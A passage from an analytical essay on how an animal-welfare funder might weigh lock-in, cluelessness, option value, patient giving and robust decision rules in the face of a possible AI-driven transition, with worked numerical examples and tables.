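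Lock-in reduces how much the funder has to predict. Normally an effect in year 500 depends on everything that happens before then. But if a good state locks in during year 8, the funder only has to forecast the events of those eight years and how good and stable the state is. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of locking in such a state by one percentage point. The state is worth 100 units a year and has a 0.1% chance of ending in any year, so it lasts 1,000 years on average. The campaign is then worth 0.01 × 100 × 1,000 = 1,000 units, which is more than the fast reform's 739.

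*The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad 2021) discusses a real example, the tracking of dangerous asteroids. The US Congress funded the Space Guard Survey, a set of projects that since the 1990s has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of $70 million. The survey does well on all four questions. Extinction is permanent, and preventing it matters in any world where humanity would otherwise have survived, and is good if humanity's survival is good. The most specific objection is that the survey may lead to research on deflecting asteroids, which could produce dangerous technology.

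Thorstad calculates that the asteroid survey cost about $7 per expected future life, compared with several thousand dollars to save a life through the best charities addressing present needs. He assumes that a large asteroid hits the Earth once in 6,000 centuries, that an undetected impact has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that the future would otherwise contain ten trillion lives. But the $7 figure leaves out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact in the next century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 per life, which is more than the charities' cost. The survey becomes competitive if the future would contain about a hundred trillion lives. Thorstad cites estimates from ten trillion to 10 to the power 55, so his conclusion holds for nearly all of that range but fails at ten trillion, the cautious estimate he chose.

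Thorstad thinks such cases are unusual, partly because even very large events often leave few traces. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Other studies find lasting effects, such as lower trust in the African regions that suffered most from the slave trade, but Thorstad considers these findings few and controversial.

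People may also be unable to tell whether a lasting effect was good. Rome's destruction of Carthage helped secure its empire and changed the course of Western civilisation. Thorstad notes that it is still very hard to say whether that was for the better.

DiGiovanni doubts that lock-in makes the funder's problem manageable. Nobody has experience shaping the values of a superintelligent AI, so he thinks our influence on those values is hard to predict even if the lock-in comes within ten years. If AI compresses a century of technological change into that decade, we are in much the same position as someone in 1900 trying to predict the year 2000.

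He also shows that it is not enough to know which outcomes are better and which way an intervention mostly pushes. In his example, the future may be benevolent, rogue or malevolent, in descending order of value. An intervention moves 10 percentage points of probability from rogue to benevolent, but also moves 1 point from rogue to malevolent. The change in expected value is

0.10 × (benevolent − rogue) − 0.01 × (rogue − malevolent)

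The intervention's expected value is negative if the gap in value between the rogue and malevolent futures is more than ten times the gap between the benevolent and rogue ones. Suppose the benevolent future is better than the rogue one by 100 to 1,000 units, and the rogue future is better than the malevolent one by 100 to 5,000. The intervention's expected value is then imprecise, ranging from −40 to 99 units, which includes zero.

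By the same formula, the intervention is positive throughout if the funder has good reason to think that the second gap is at most five times the first. We can set such a limit for some lock-ins. When a campaign against a purchase mandate backfires, it makes the same mandate more likely, and raising the chance of the mandate by one percentage point does as much harm as lowering it by one point does good. Side effects aside, the funder then only has to judge whether the campaign is expected to raise or lower that chance. Setting a limit is much harder for AI values, because a bad result could be a new kind of future.

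Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, goes further, arguing that serious attempts to shape the long-term future have effects that are hard to predict and are prone to backfire, for systematic reasons. For example, a warning about a danger can draw attention to it, and a technology that protects people may also have harmful uses. Greaves recommended long-term work as a response to complex cluelessness, but Friederich thinks such work is a poor way to avoid cluelessness and that near-term work has better prospects of reducing it.

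A reader of DiGiovanni's work argued that the effects of our actions shrink over time and space. DiGiovanni replied that a lock-in within our lifetimes is not too implausible, so it seems overconfident to assign a vanishingly small probability to our actions deciding between two futures of enormously different value. The reader answered that without our action a similarly valuable lock-in would probably happen slightly later, so after about 100 years our action would make almost no difference. This answer matters for question 1 because, if another group would have won the same rule two years later, the funder should claim only two years of its benefits, however long the rule lasts.

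Another reply, in *Beyond intervention and inaction*, is that it can be rational to explore without knowing where that will lead. Research on how AI systems work, or on early signs of danger, gives us feedback we can use, whereas doing nothing leaves us as ignorant as before. But DiGiovanni applies his argument to research too, since thinking about which interventions are robust might lead someone to attempt one that does more harm than whatever they would otherwise have done.

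Under Vaintrob and West's standard, such a bare possibility would not cancel a specific benefit, because the opposing reason has to be about equally strong. DiGiovanni would answer that we have no reliable way to tell which reason is stronger. The test is useful only to someone who thinks we can sometimes make that comparison. The comparison seems possible for asteroid tracking and for a bill that legislators are already debating, but much harder for the values of a future AI.

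### The record of long-range forecasts

The funder has to make long-range forecasts to say in which worlds an effect would last and whether it would be good there. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), examined past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead. Learning much from them was difficult, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to be checked for accuracy. The review therefore gives the funder no evidence that long-range forecasts are usually accurate, but it doesn't show that they fail either.

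The funder can at least make forecasts that are specific enough to check, such as "In 2032, US law will still require the government to buy surplus farm products" rather than "Factory farming will be entrenched." If the specific forecast turned out to be wrong, the funder would have evidence that the mechanism is weaker than it looked. But nobody can check the last step, from a law in force before the transition to its effects afterwards, until it is too late to change the decision.

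Political scientists have argued about whether such forecasts are possible. Robert Jervis studied system effects, the indirect and delayed results that arise when many people and states react to one another. In 2012, he suggested that it may be better not to try to predict effects we can't foresee, and that accepting these limits can leave us freer to act on our ideals. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* pairs this with a reply in the same journal issue by Philip Tetlock, who studies expert judgement, and two co-authors. They argued that some things remain predictable despite system effects, and that understanding those effects can help us predict more.

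A good record of forecasting short-range political questions is little evidence of skill at forecasting long-run effects, as DiGiovanni objected to Lewis. The answers to short-range questions depend mostly on how people respond to familiar pressures. But forecasting whether an AI regulation will prevent or cause a bad lock-in requires predicting how a new kind of intelligence will develop and what it will do with power.

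He also points to superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Even after extensive debate, their probabilities for risks from AI differ by several orders of magnitude, so a good record on elections doesn't ensure a good estimate of AI risk.

Errors also multiply. If the value of a lock-in is the product of five factors, and each could be half or double the funder's best guess, the true value could be anywhere from 1/32 to 32 times the estimate. To tell whether the effect is good or bad, the funder has to compare the chances of helping and of doing harm, which may both be tiny. In the purchase mandate example, the campaign became harmful once its chance of alerting the lobby exceeded 4%, and no forecasting record shows that anyone can tell a 3% chance of this kind from a 5% one.

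### Reformers before earlier transitions

The Industrial Revolution was also a large transition, so we can ask what an altruist living before it, or early in it, could have got right. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagines one in 1800. He thinks this person might have correctly guessed the importance of world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom, and institutions that let everyone gain. Promoting these may have been close to the best thing anyone could do then, which suggests to him that they may still be among our best options.

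Campaigners against slavery, for example, did not need to foresee railways or factories to know that abolition would be good in an industrial world. Many countries, religions and political systems also survived industrialisation, so earlier reforms could carry over through them.

Abolition does well on the four questions because new laws and changed moral attitudes could outlast the old economy, and the people they protected would still want to be free in an industrial society, whatever work they did. So abolition would have been good in almost every future a campaigner might reasonably have expected.

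Other efforts look much worse. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages trying to improve the long-term future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never considered the benefits of science. The alchemists who developed gunpowder were reportedly looking for eternal life and could hardly have imagined modern war. Even the altruist in 1800 may have had mixed results. DiGiovanni points out that some twentieth-century dictators were inspired by ambitious philosophical ideas, and that peace and stability helped factory farming grow.

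These examples are weak evidence about the funder's choice. We remember abolition partly because it succeeded and partly because we share the abolitionists' values. A fair test would list everything reformers in 1800 believed would do lasting good, including forgotten causes, and count how many turned out well. The result would still depend on whose goals we used to judge them. Philosophical reflection did well if the goal was human welfare over the next two centuries, but DiGiovanni notes that it was a disaster by the standards of someone who wanted to save immortal souls and saw modern philosophy draw people away from religion.

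The AI-driven transition that the funder expects may also change whose welfare is at stake. The Industrial Revolution changed how people worked and lived, but peace and freedom remained good for them, mainly because they still had human bodies and much the same needs. After a transition driven by AI, many of the beings affected might be digital minds or animals that nobody has bred yet, and past success is little evidence of what would be good for them.

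A reformer in 1800 who cared about animals would have faced the same difficulty. The obvious animals to help were the horses and oxen that pulled carts and ploughs. Treating them better would have prevented a great deal of suffering, but most of the benefit would have ended when engines replaced them. The reformer would have had no reason to expect sheds holding tens of thousands of hens. A general law against cruelty could have covered both the oxen and the hens. Several countries passed such laws in the nineteenth century, but the laws did not stop farmers from building the sheds.

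## Calculating what flexible capacity is worth

A funder who cannot find a robust intervention now may recognise one later, which is the main reason to pay for the flexible team. Economists worked out how to value this kind of flexibility in the 1970s, while studying whether to develop wild land.

### Irreversible choices and learning

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that its owner can develop now, develop later or leave alone. Development cannot be undone, and the owner does not yet know how its later benefits will compare with those of untouched land, but expects to find out. Arrow and Fisher showed that the prospect of finding out strengthens the case for postponing development. Henry (1974) presented the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

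Suppose development is worth 30 this year. After that it will turn out to be worth either 100 or −80, with equal probability, while untouched land is worth nothing. Developing now has an expected value of 30 + 10 = 40. An owner who waits and learns will develop only in the good case, which is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. An owner who waits but learns nothing can expect only 10. The difference between 50 and 10 is the quasi-option value:

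quasi-option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

E stands for expected value. The first term is what the owner expects from choosing after learning, and the second is what they expect from choosing on today's averages. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the difference is never negative and does not depend on the owner disliking risk. It is never negative because the owner can always ignore what they learn and choose as before.

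Developing now can still be the better choice when the quasi-option value is positive. If development is worth 60 this year instead of 30, developing now yields 70 and waiting yields 50, although the quasi-option value is still 40. The economist A. M. Freeman had denied that quasi-option value is always positive, but Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that he had calculated the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative. Arrow and Fisher had themselves written that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

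Fisher shows that the formula above matches the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for a firm deciding when to build a factory. Suppose the factory costs 1,000 and makes one item a year, which sells for 100 today. From next year the price will be either 150 or 50 forever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building today produces sales with an expected value of 1,100, so the expected profit is 100. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it loses the first sale but avoids building a factory that would lose money, and its expected profit rises to about 295 in today's terms. A firm that builds today because the expected profit is positive therefore gives up about 195. Fisher adds that the right to postpone and the information gained by waiting are each valuable only because the firm also has the other.

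The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn as the three elements that give rise to quasi-option value. It notes that costs as well as benefits can be irreversible, as when someone buys a fishing fleet that has no other use. The funder faces both kinds of irreversibility, because it cannot get back money spent on the wrong project or help an animal that died while the team was waiting.

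### Larger menus and better information

A team that could run either of two projects has a larger menu than one committed to a single project. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Someone who already knows what they will want should value a menu at the value of its best item, so two menus combined should be worth only as much to them as the better of the two. Kreps allowed for people who strictly prefer the combined menu to either part. He showed that, under fairly mild conditions, they behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes and valued each menu by the best item it offers in each possible case.

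This result also shows that a third project adds no value if the team would never choose it, however different it is from the other two.

*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's analysis, which Kreps had by then reinterpreted as a model of unforeseen contingencies. If a person's preferences over menus meet certain conditions, they act as if they had coherent beliefs about a set of possible future preferences, even if they cannot list what might happen. The menus they prefer essentially determine that set. So a funder who is unaware of most transformed worlds can consistently pay for flexibility. The funder cannot use the theorem to work out how much to pay, though, because it takes their preferences as given and provides no way to judge whether those preferences are wise.

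Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu because they do not trust their later selves to choose well. A funder might similarly distrust a team's future managers and write restrictions into the grant.

The more information someone expects to receive, the more a flexible position is worth to them. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, made this link precise for a series of decisions and used it to explain why people hold liquid assets or delay investments they cannot reverse. Someone who expects to learn nothing does not have this reason to hold cash.

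These results are simplest when the choice is all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some of its conclusions needed modifying when a landowner could develop any fraction of the land. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less benefit in one period for more in another. For example, a funder who wanted roughly equal benefits every year would have little use for a team that achieves nothing for years and then a great deal.

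### A committed project and a flexible team

Suppose the funder thinks two transformed worlds are equally likely. In one, governments still pass laws about how producers treat animals. In the other, a few AI companies set the rules for food production. A project committed now pays +2,000 units if it suits the world that comes and −1,600 if it does not, so its expected value is

0.5 × 2,000 + 0.5 × (−1,600) = 200

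The flexible team waits to see which world is arriving. Let q be the probability that it identifies the world correctly, and s the probability that it can still act by then. Its expected value is

s × [2,000q − 1,600(1 − q)] = s(3,600q − 1,600)

With q = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the team is worth 820 units, about four times as much as the committed project and more than the fast reform's 739. With q = 0.6 and the same s, the team is worth only 280.

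| Chance of being able to act (s) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.75 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 140 | 275 | 410 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 280 | 550 | 820 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 420 | 825 | 1,230 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 200 | 560 | 1,100 | 1,640 | 2,000 |

At q = 0.9, the team beats the fast reform only if s is above about 0.45. A team that never misjudges the world (q = 1) still needs an s above 0.37, and a team that is certain to be able to act (s = 1) still needs a q above 0.65. At s = 0.5, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 18 units to the team's value and does not change the committed project's value, as we would expect from Jones and Ostroy's result.

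The first column shows a team that learns nothing. It chooses a project effectively by coin toss and may not get the chance to carry the project out, so the team is never worth more than the 200 units available from committing today.

We can use that column to separate the quasi-option value from the rest of the team's value. A team with s = 0.5 is worth 100 units without learning and 820 with q = 0.9, so its quasi-option value is 720. Its advantage over committing now is only 620, because waiting without learning is worth 100 units less than committing now. Freeman missed this distinction between quasi-option value and the advantage of waiting. If q were 0.55, the quasi-option value would still be 90, but the team would be worth 190, less than the 200 from committing now, so the funder should commit now.

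The value of q must reflect the team's ability both to notice which world has arrived and to work out which project does good there. A transformed world may be so unfamiliar that finding new ways to help takes years and many mistakes. To count the team's effects after the transition, the funder needs a specific reason to think q is well above one half. If the funder can say only that q lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the team could be worth anywhere from 280 to 820 units when s = 0.5, and the funder cannot rank it against the fast reform.

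### When waiting pays

Information is useful to the team only if it could change the team's choice. Suppose the funder is 90% confident that governments will still make the rules. Committing now to the project for that world is worth 0.9 × 2,000 − 0.1 × 1,600 = 1,640 units. If the team instead waits for a signal that is right 90% of the time, and the signal points to the other world, the funder should then consider the two worlds equally likely. The team would still have no reason to switch projects, so the signal is worth nothing despite its accuracy. With s = 0.5, waiting would halve the project's value for no gain.

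The team must also learn while it can still act. If it waits until it is nearly certain, it can lose more value from the reduced chance to act than it gains from greater accuracy. For example, it might have a q of 0.75 and an s of 0.8 if it acts in year 3, but a q of 0.95 and an s of 0.4 if it acts in year 8. The early project is worth 880 units and the late one 728, which is less than the fast reform is worth.

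The team can act only if its money and staff survive, the people in charge still want to use them for the original purpose, and whoever holds power lets them. If these conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of holding, s is about 0.51. At 70% each, s is about 0.34, and a team with a q of 0.9 is worth about 560 units. The formula assigns zero value to a team that loses its purpose, although people with other aims could use its capacity to do harm.

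So far the team has learned by watching the world change, but sometimes people can learn only by acting. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells off the Californian coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They agree with Freeman that this strengthens the case for some development now. But they think that in most decisions about preserving nature, the important uncertainty is about the environment, and that research can reduce it without any development. How much to develop in order to learn depends on how much each further step would teach, so if one well reveals everything, there is no need to drill more for information.

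Both kinds of learning matter to the funder. The team can't learn from a pilot project today which transformed world will come, so it has to wait to find out. But people learn to negotiate with companies or draft a law largely by doing it, and a team that spends five years only reading forecasts may be unable to run the project it finally chooses. Some small, ordinary campaigns could therefore raise the team's q and s while helping animals in the meantime.

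### How unpredictability can count against flexibility

Less predictability strengthens the case for keeping our options open if it means more is at stake in the choice between projects while q and s stay the same. Suppose a matching project yields +3,000 units and a mismatched one −2,600. The committed project is still worth 200, but the team with q = 0.9 and s = 0.5 is now worth 1,220 instead of 820, because it gets most of the larger gains and avoids most of the larger losses.

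But q and s may fall. If AI systems replace companies and ministries within a few months, the team has less time to understand events, and the courts, banks and contacts it relies on may be among the first to disappear. If q falls to 0.7 and s to 0.35, the team is worth 462 units even with the larger stakes. That is still more than the committed project but well below the fast reform.

Unawareness can lower the team's value too. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a third world that nobody has imagined, in which both planned projects would lose 1,600 units. With the original payoffs, the committed project's expected value falls from 200 to −160. The team's value depends on how it reacts. If it recognises that something new has happened and does nothing, it is worth 656 units. If it mistakes the third world for one of the other two, it is worth 496. If it can design a suitable project on the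 spot, its value stays at 820.

Surprises therefore do more damage to a project committed to one future than to the team. They may also do more damage to the team than to the fast reform, whose 739 units all come before the transition. Unpredictability can thus be a reason to prefer the team to a long-range commitment without being a reason to prefer it to helping animals now.

### What delay saves and what it costs

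If the team waits, it may have better tools when it acts. If AI cut the cost of the work by a third, the same budget would pay for one and a half times as much, raising the team's total from 820 units to 1,230. The total for a team with a q of 0.6 would rise only from 280 to 420, so cheaper tools do not make up for poor judgement about how to use them. The gain is also smaller if the tools are cheap for everyone, because another organisation might do the work without the funder's money, and an industry opposed to the project could use the tools to resist it.

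The team also has running costs while it waits, which the figure of 820 units leaves out. If salaries and rent use up more than about 10% of the budget and the project shrinks in proportion, the fast reform is again worth more than waiting.

A laying hen on a commercial farm lives for less than two years, so a team that acts in year 8 will help hens born several generations later. This doesn't change the comparison for a funder who cares only about total benefit, because the fast reform's 739 already includes its benefits in the years before then. But some people think we owe more to those who are suffering now. A funder who gives the fast reform's beneficiaries 11% more weight than the team's would choose the reform.

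### Investing to give later

Money is the most flexible capacity, and it can grow when invested. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that some donors should invest for a very long time before giving. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $17 million in 200 years, and whoever gives it away then will know more than we do.

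Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives a further reason, which depends on what other donors do. In the paper's model, two funders support the same cause, but one discounts the future more heavily. In the simplest version, the impatient funder pays for everything until some date while the patient one only invests, and the patient funder pays for everything after that. The impatient funder gains from going first because it can spend faster, knowing the patient funder will cover the later years.

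In this model, Trammell finds that when a patient funder holds only a small share of the cause's money, a minimum spending rate that forces it to spend early is almost as bad for it as losing its whole budget. He applies this to donor-advised funds, American accounts that hold money for later charitable giving. Critics often describe the money in these accounts as charity withheld, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2021 would have made donors pay it out sooner. Trammell shows that saving can be a reasonable response to other funders' impatience.

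His paper also includes the standard formula for someone who spends down a fund alone. If the benefit of spending rises with its logarithm, so that each doubling does equal good, the best plan is to spend a share of the fund equal to the discount rate each year. With a 5% return and a 2% discount rate, the fund grows by 3% a year. If the money also has a 10% chance each year of becoming useless, the discount rate rises to 12% and the fund shrinks by 7% a year, so about half of it is gone after ten years. A patient donor who takes the transition seriously might therefore keep some money in reserve, but would not let it accumulate for centuries.

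Tristan Cook helped to build a model of when to spend money on AGI safety. As Cook describes it, funders can hold capital until a "fire alarm", when it becomes clear that AGI is near, and then spend it all, possibly with better returns than before. Trammell found a subtle problem in how the model did this, and Cook has not recalculated the results. Cook guesses that capital will most likely not be useful by then, and that donors should give more aggressively now. In the terms used here, he expects q to rise at the alarm but s to be low.

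MacAskill is more favourable to saving for a period of very rapid AI progress. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) quotes him dividing donors' options into funding what they would have funded anyway, investing to give more in the coming years, and spending now in ways that let them give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. He thinks the last will often look best. The essay partly agrees, but argues that donating now creates more opportunities to donate within one to five years. If so, donors who only save may later have too few good organisations to fund.

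One participant in the discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* objected more harshly that either things will have gone too badly for money to help, or they will be going well, funding will be abundant, and the best opportunities will already be gone. This objection leaves out the case in which the outcome is still open and money is scarce. The argument for saving depends on how likely that case is.

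*We need unhobbled donors* also predicts that a large amount of charitable money will arrive, slowly and unevenly. It urges small donors to give before then, especially to projects that the biggest funders will neglect. Trammell's model supports the same advice if the prediction is right. In the model, a patient donor saves because others spend too early, so a patient donor who expects others to spend heavily later should give early.

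Another objection is that the beneficiaries could save the money themselves. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (December 2025) describes a gift of $10 billion to poor people through GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash transfers. If the recipients invest it at 7% a year, they will have $8.68 trillion by 2126. A donor who keeps the money needs a reason to think this is better than letting the recipients decide. The objection is much weaker for the funder, whose beneficiaries are hens and cannot invest, and it does not apply to a donor who is waiting to learn which cause to support.

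### Counting option value twice

The team's value of 820 units already includes the 720 units of quasi-option value, so adding something for flexibility would count them twice and give 1,540. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a correction for people who have replaced uncertain outcomes with their averages, not a separate benefit that an analyst can estimate on its own and add. A funder would need the correction if it had valued the team at 100 units, as if the team would choose blindly, but not if it had already allowed for learning.

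Funders can make the same mistake when they value grants that keep a small field alive. Some animal advocates suggest that large funders should give a little to research on wild animals, because losing the field would be a serious loss even if it has only a 10% chance of remaining relevant over the next twenty years. That is a sensible reason for a grant, but if the funder's estimate of the field's value already includes what its researchers might achieve in that 10% of cases, adding a bonus for the option would count it twice.

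Hanemann also distinguished quasi-option value from the value of information for the whole decision. In the first land example, the owner's best total is 40 without learning and 50 with it, so learning is worth 10, although the quasi-option value is 40. When development is worth 60 this year, the owner develops immediately and would pay nothing to learn more later. A funder deciding how much to spend on research should therefore estimate how much the research would improve on the best choice available without it, which may be the fast reform.

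The funder can also count a risk twice. The s of 0.5 already includes the chance that the transition leaves the team unable to act. If the funder also discounted the team's 820 units at 12% a year for a five-year wait, as it did for the other options, their value would fall to 450, and the fast reform would appear much better. The funder should include each risk in either s or the hazard rate, but not both, and record which risks s covers.

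## Comparing the options across scenarios

The estimate of 739 units for the fast reform assumes a total hazard of 12%, and the estimate of 820 for the flexible team assumes an even chance that it will be able to act. The funder's board might dispute either assumption. Policy analysts who face similar disputes over reservoirs or flood defences often leave probabilities until late in the analysis. They first work out how each option would perform in many possible futures, then look for one that does acceptably well in most of them.

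Planning only for the most likely future would be much riskier. Ord, writing for Forethought, divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms. In that forecast, transformative AI has a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A plan that suits only the next term, the most likely one, has about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

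### Robust Decision Making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe a method that they and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research institute. Analysts now call it Robust Decision Making. It has four steps, which they repeat as often as necessary:

1. The people involved list their options, the uncertain facts they cannot control, their measures of success and the ways these might be connected.
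2. A computer model runs each option through hundreds or even millions of combinations of assumptions.
3. Analysts search the results for futures in which an option does badly, and work out what those futures have in common.
4. They change the option so that it does better in those futures, or add a new one, and run the model again.

If the best option still fails in some futures, the analysts ask how likely those futures would have to be for another option to be better.

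Lempert and colleagues tried the method on environmental policy for the twenty-first century. None of the fixed policies they tested was robust. They settled on a policy that sets ten-year environmental milestones and adjusts its measures every year to meet them, within a limit on costs. They then asked a group of RAND experts to invent surprises and tested the policy against them. Such testing reduces unawareness, but only of surprises that the experts can imagine.

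*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in southern California, used the method for a real decision. The agency's 2005 plan ignored climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and how well the agency would carry out its plans. In about 120 of them, the total cost was at least 20% higher than the agency's best estimate.

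The plan was expensive only when three things happened together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least a 3% fall in the share of that water reaching the aquifers, and larger climate effects than expected on imported water. RAND then tested a version with the same first steps, in which the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and take further action if the gap grew too large. That change alone reduced the number of expensive cases to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with extra early work on recycling and water storage, which reduced the number to 25.

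The method's developers produced these results by modelling the plan, and the results don't cover how it has performed since. They still show how an agency can improve a plan without first agreeing on a forecast.

The method can also show that no option is safe. In 2026, analysts tested each proposed way of operating the Colorado River's reservoirs on 400 sequences of river flow (RiverWare, 2026). The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) concluded that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water use might not stabilise the reservoirs.

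### Three rules and one table

The funder can do a small version of this analysis by hand. The table gives each option's value in three scenarios, with its regret in brackets. *Regret* is how far an option's value falls below that of the best option in the same scenario.

| Scenario | Fast reform | Slow programme | Flexible team |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transition for decades | 4,900 (6,900) | 11,800 (0) | 2,000 (9,800) |
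| Early transition, no room to act | 700 (0) | 0 (700) | 0 (700) |
| Early transition, room to act | 700 (940) | 0 (1,640) | 1,640 (0) |

The first row shows the earlier values, rounded, with only ordinary decay, and assumes 2,000 units for the team. In the other rows, the fast reform runs for seven years and the slow programme's law never takes effect. The team produces 1,640 units if it is able to act and judges the new conditions correctly nine times in ten.

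Under *maximin*, the funder chooses the option with the best worst case. This is the fast reform, which never yields less than 700 units, while each of the others yields nothing in at least one scenario.

Under *minimax regret*, the funder chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The fast reform could fall short of the best choice by up to 6,900 units, the team by up to 9,800 and the slow programme by up to 1,640, so the funder chooses the slow programme.

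*Robust satisficing* means choosing the option that gives an acceptable result across the widest range of scenarios. If the minimum acceptable result is 500 units, the fast reform meets it in all three scenarios, the team in two and the slow programme in one, so the funder again chooses the fast reform.

Small changes to these rules lead to different choices:

| Rule | Fast reform | Slow programme | Flexible team | Choice |
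|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: worst value | 700 | 0 | 0 | Fast reform |
| Minimax regret: largest regret | 6,900 | 1,640 | 9,800 | Slow programme |
| Largest regret as a share of the best value | 58% | 100% | 100% | Fast reform |
| Scenarios with at least 500 units | 3 | 1 | 2 | Fast reform |
| Scenarios with at least 1,000 units | 1 | 1 | 2 | Flexible team |
| Scenarios with at least 5,000 units | 0 | 1 | 0 | Slow programme |
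| Average with equal weights | 2,100 | 3,933 | 1,213 | Slow programme |

Lempert and colleagues offer both absolute and relative measures of regret, which support different options here. They define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of futures, but let decision-makers define "small". If it means less than 1,000 units, each of the three options meets that threshold in two scenarios, so the definition does not distinguish between them.

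### Why robustness measures disagree

Disagreements like these also occur in much larger studies. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, list earlier comparisons in environmental planning in which different options looked best under different measures. They explain the differences by breaking each measure into three steps. An analyst first decides whether to use an option's results as they stand, convert them into regrets or mark them as pass or fail. The analyst then chooses which scenarios to count, and finally combines the results into one number.

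Maximin and minimax regret both depend on each option's single worst scenario, but maximin uses the option's value there, while minimax regret uses its shortfall from the best option in that scenario. The fast reform's value is lowest in an early transition, but its regret is highest when there is no transition, because the slow programme would have produced far more. Satisficing uses every scenario but ignores how far a result is above or below the threshold, so the slow programme scores the same whether it produces 501 units or 11,800.

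McPhail and colleagues note that if one option does better than another in every scenario, all the measures will rank the two in the same order. The rankings are most likely to differ when each option is ahead in a different scenario and the measures treat the results differently, as in the funder's table.

They suggest choosing a measure to suit the decision. A city's water supply has to meet demand, so a pass mark makes sense. If the city is also worried about building expensive plants it will never need, it should look at regret. The funder has no natural pass mark, because nothing special happens to the animals at 500 units. It would have one if, for example, it had promised donors a minimum result.

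### What could justify these rules?

In *Tough enough?* (2022), Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether robust satisficing is a good rule for decisions with very long-run effects. The rule could be defended by showing that people who use it make better decisions, but the policies chosen this way are too recent for anyone to have seen their effects over a century. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore think the case for the rule has to rest mainly on argument.

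The main argument is that the plan that looks best under the funder's best-guess probabilities may be poor, or even disastrous, under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. This is a good reason to check other probabilities, but it gives the funder no basis for choosing among the three rules.

The rules based on a single extreme ignore evidence that everyone accepts. If the whole board agrees that there is a 99% chance of an early transition, minimax regret still selects the slow programme, although its expected value is 118 units and the fast reform's is 742. If the board instead agrees that there is a 99% chance of no transition, maximin still selects the fast reform, although its expected value is 4,858 and the slow programme's is 11,682. Lempert and colleagues cite a warning from L. J. Savage, who introduced minimax regret, that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely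 events with large consequences.

Minimax regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the list gains an emergency scheme that yields 8,000 units in an early transition with no room to act, and nothing in the other two scenarios. The slow programme's largest regret rises to 8,000 and the fast reform's to 7,300, so the funder now chooses the fast reform instead of the slow programme. This happens even though the scheme itself ranks last, with a largest regret of 11,800.

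Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a serious fault because how finely we divide a policy into separate options is often arbitrary. They compare the available rules to voting systems in which each set of probabilities that fits the evidence is a voter. In plurality voting, each voter backs only the best option, while in approval voting, which corresponds to robust satisficing, each voter backs every option that is good enough.

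In the funder's case, suppose all ways of dividing probability among the three scenarios count equally as votes, each for the option with the highest expected value. The slow programme gets about 81% of the votes, the team 10% and the fast reform 9%. Now suppose the programme comes in ten nearly identical versions, each slightly better than the others in a tenth of the cases where the programme came first. Each version gets only about 8% of the votes, so the team wins with 10%. Approval voting avoids this result, because a voter who approves of one version will usually approve of the others.

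For this to work, the threshold must be a fixed number of units, not a permitted amount of regret, because regret changes with the list of options. Mogensen and Thorstad add that catastrophes call for a fixed threshold anyway. A climate that makes the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, in which case the regret would be zero.

They concede that their argument shows only that approval voting is better than plurality voting, and that voting systems that don't use a threshold may be better still. For the funder, the threshold is the harder problem, because raising it from 500 to 1,000 units changes the choice, and raising it to 5,000 changes the choice again.

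### Probabilities hidden in the list of scenarios

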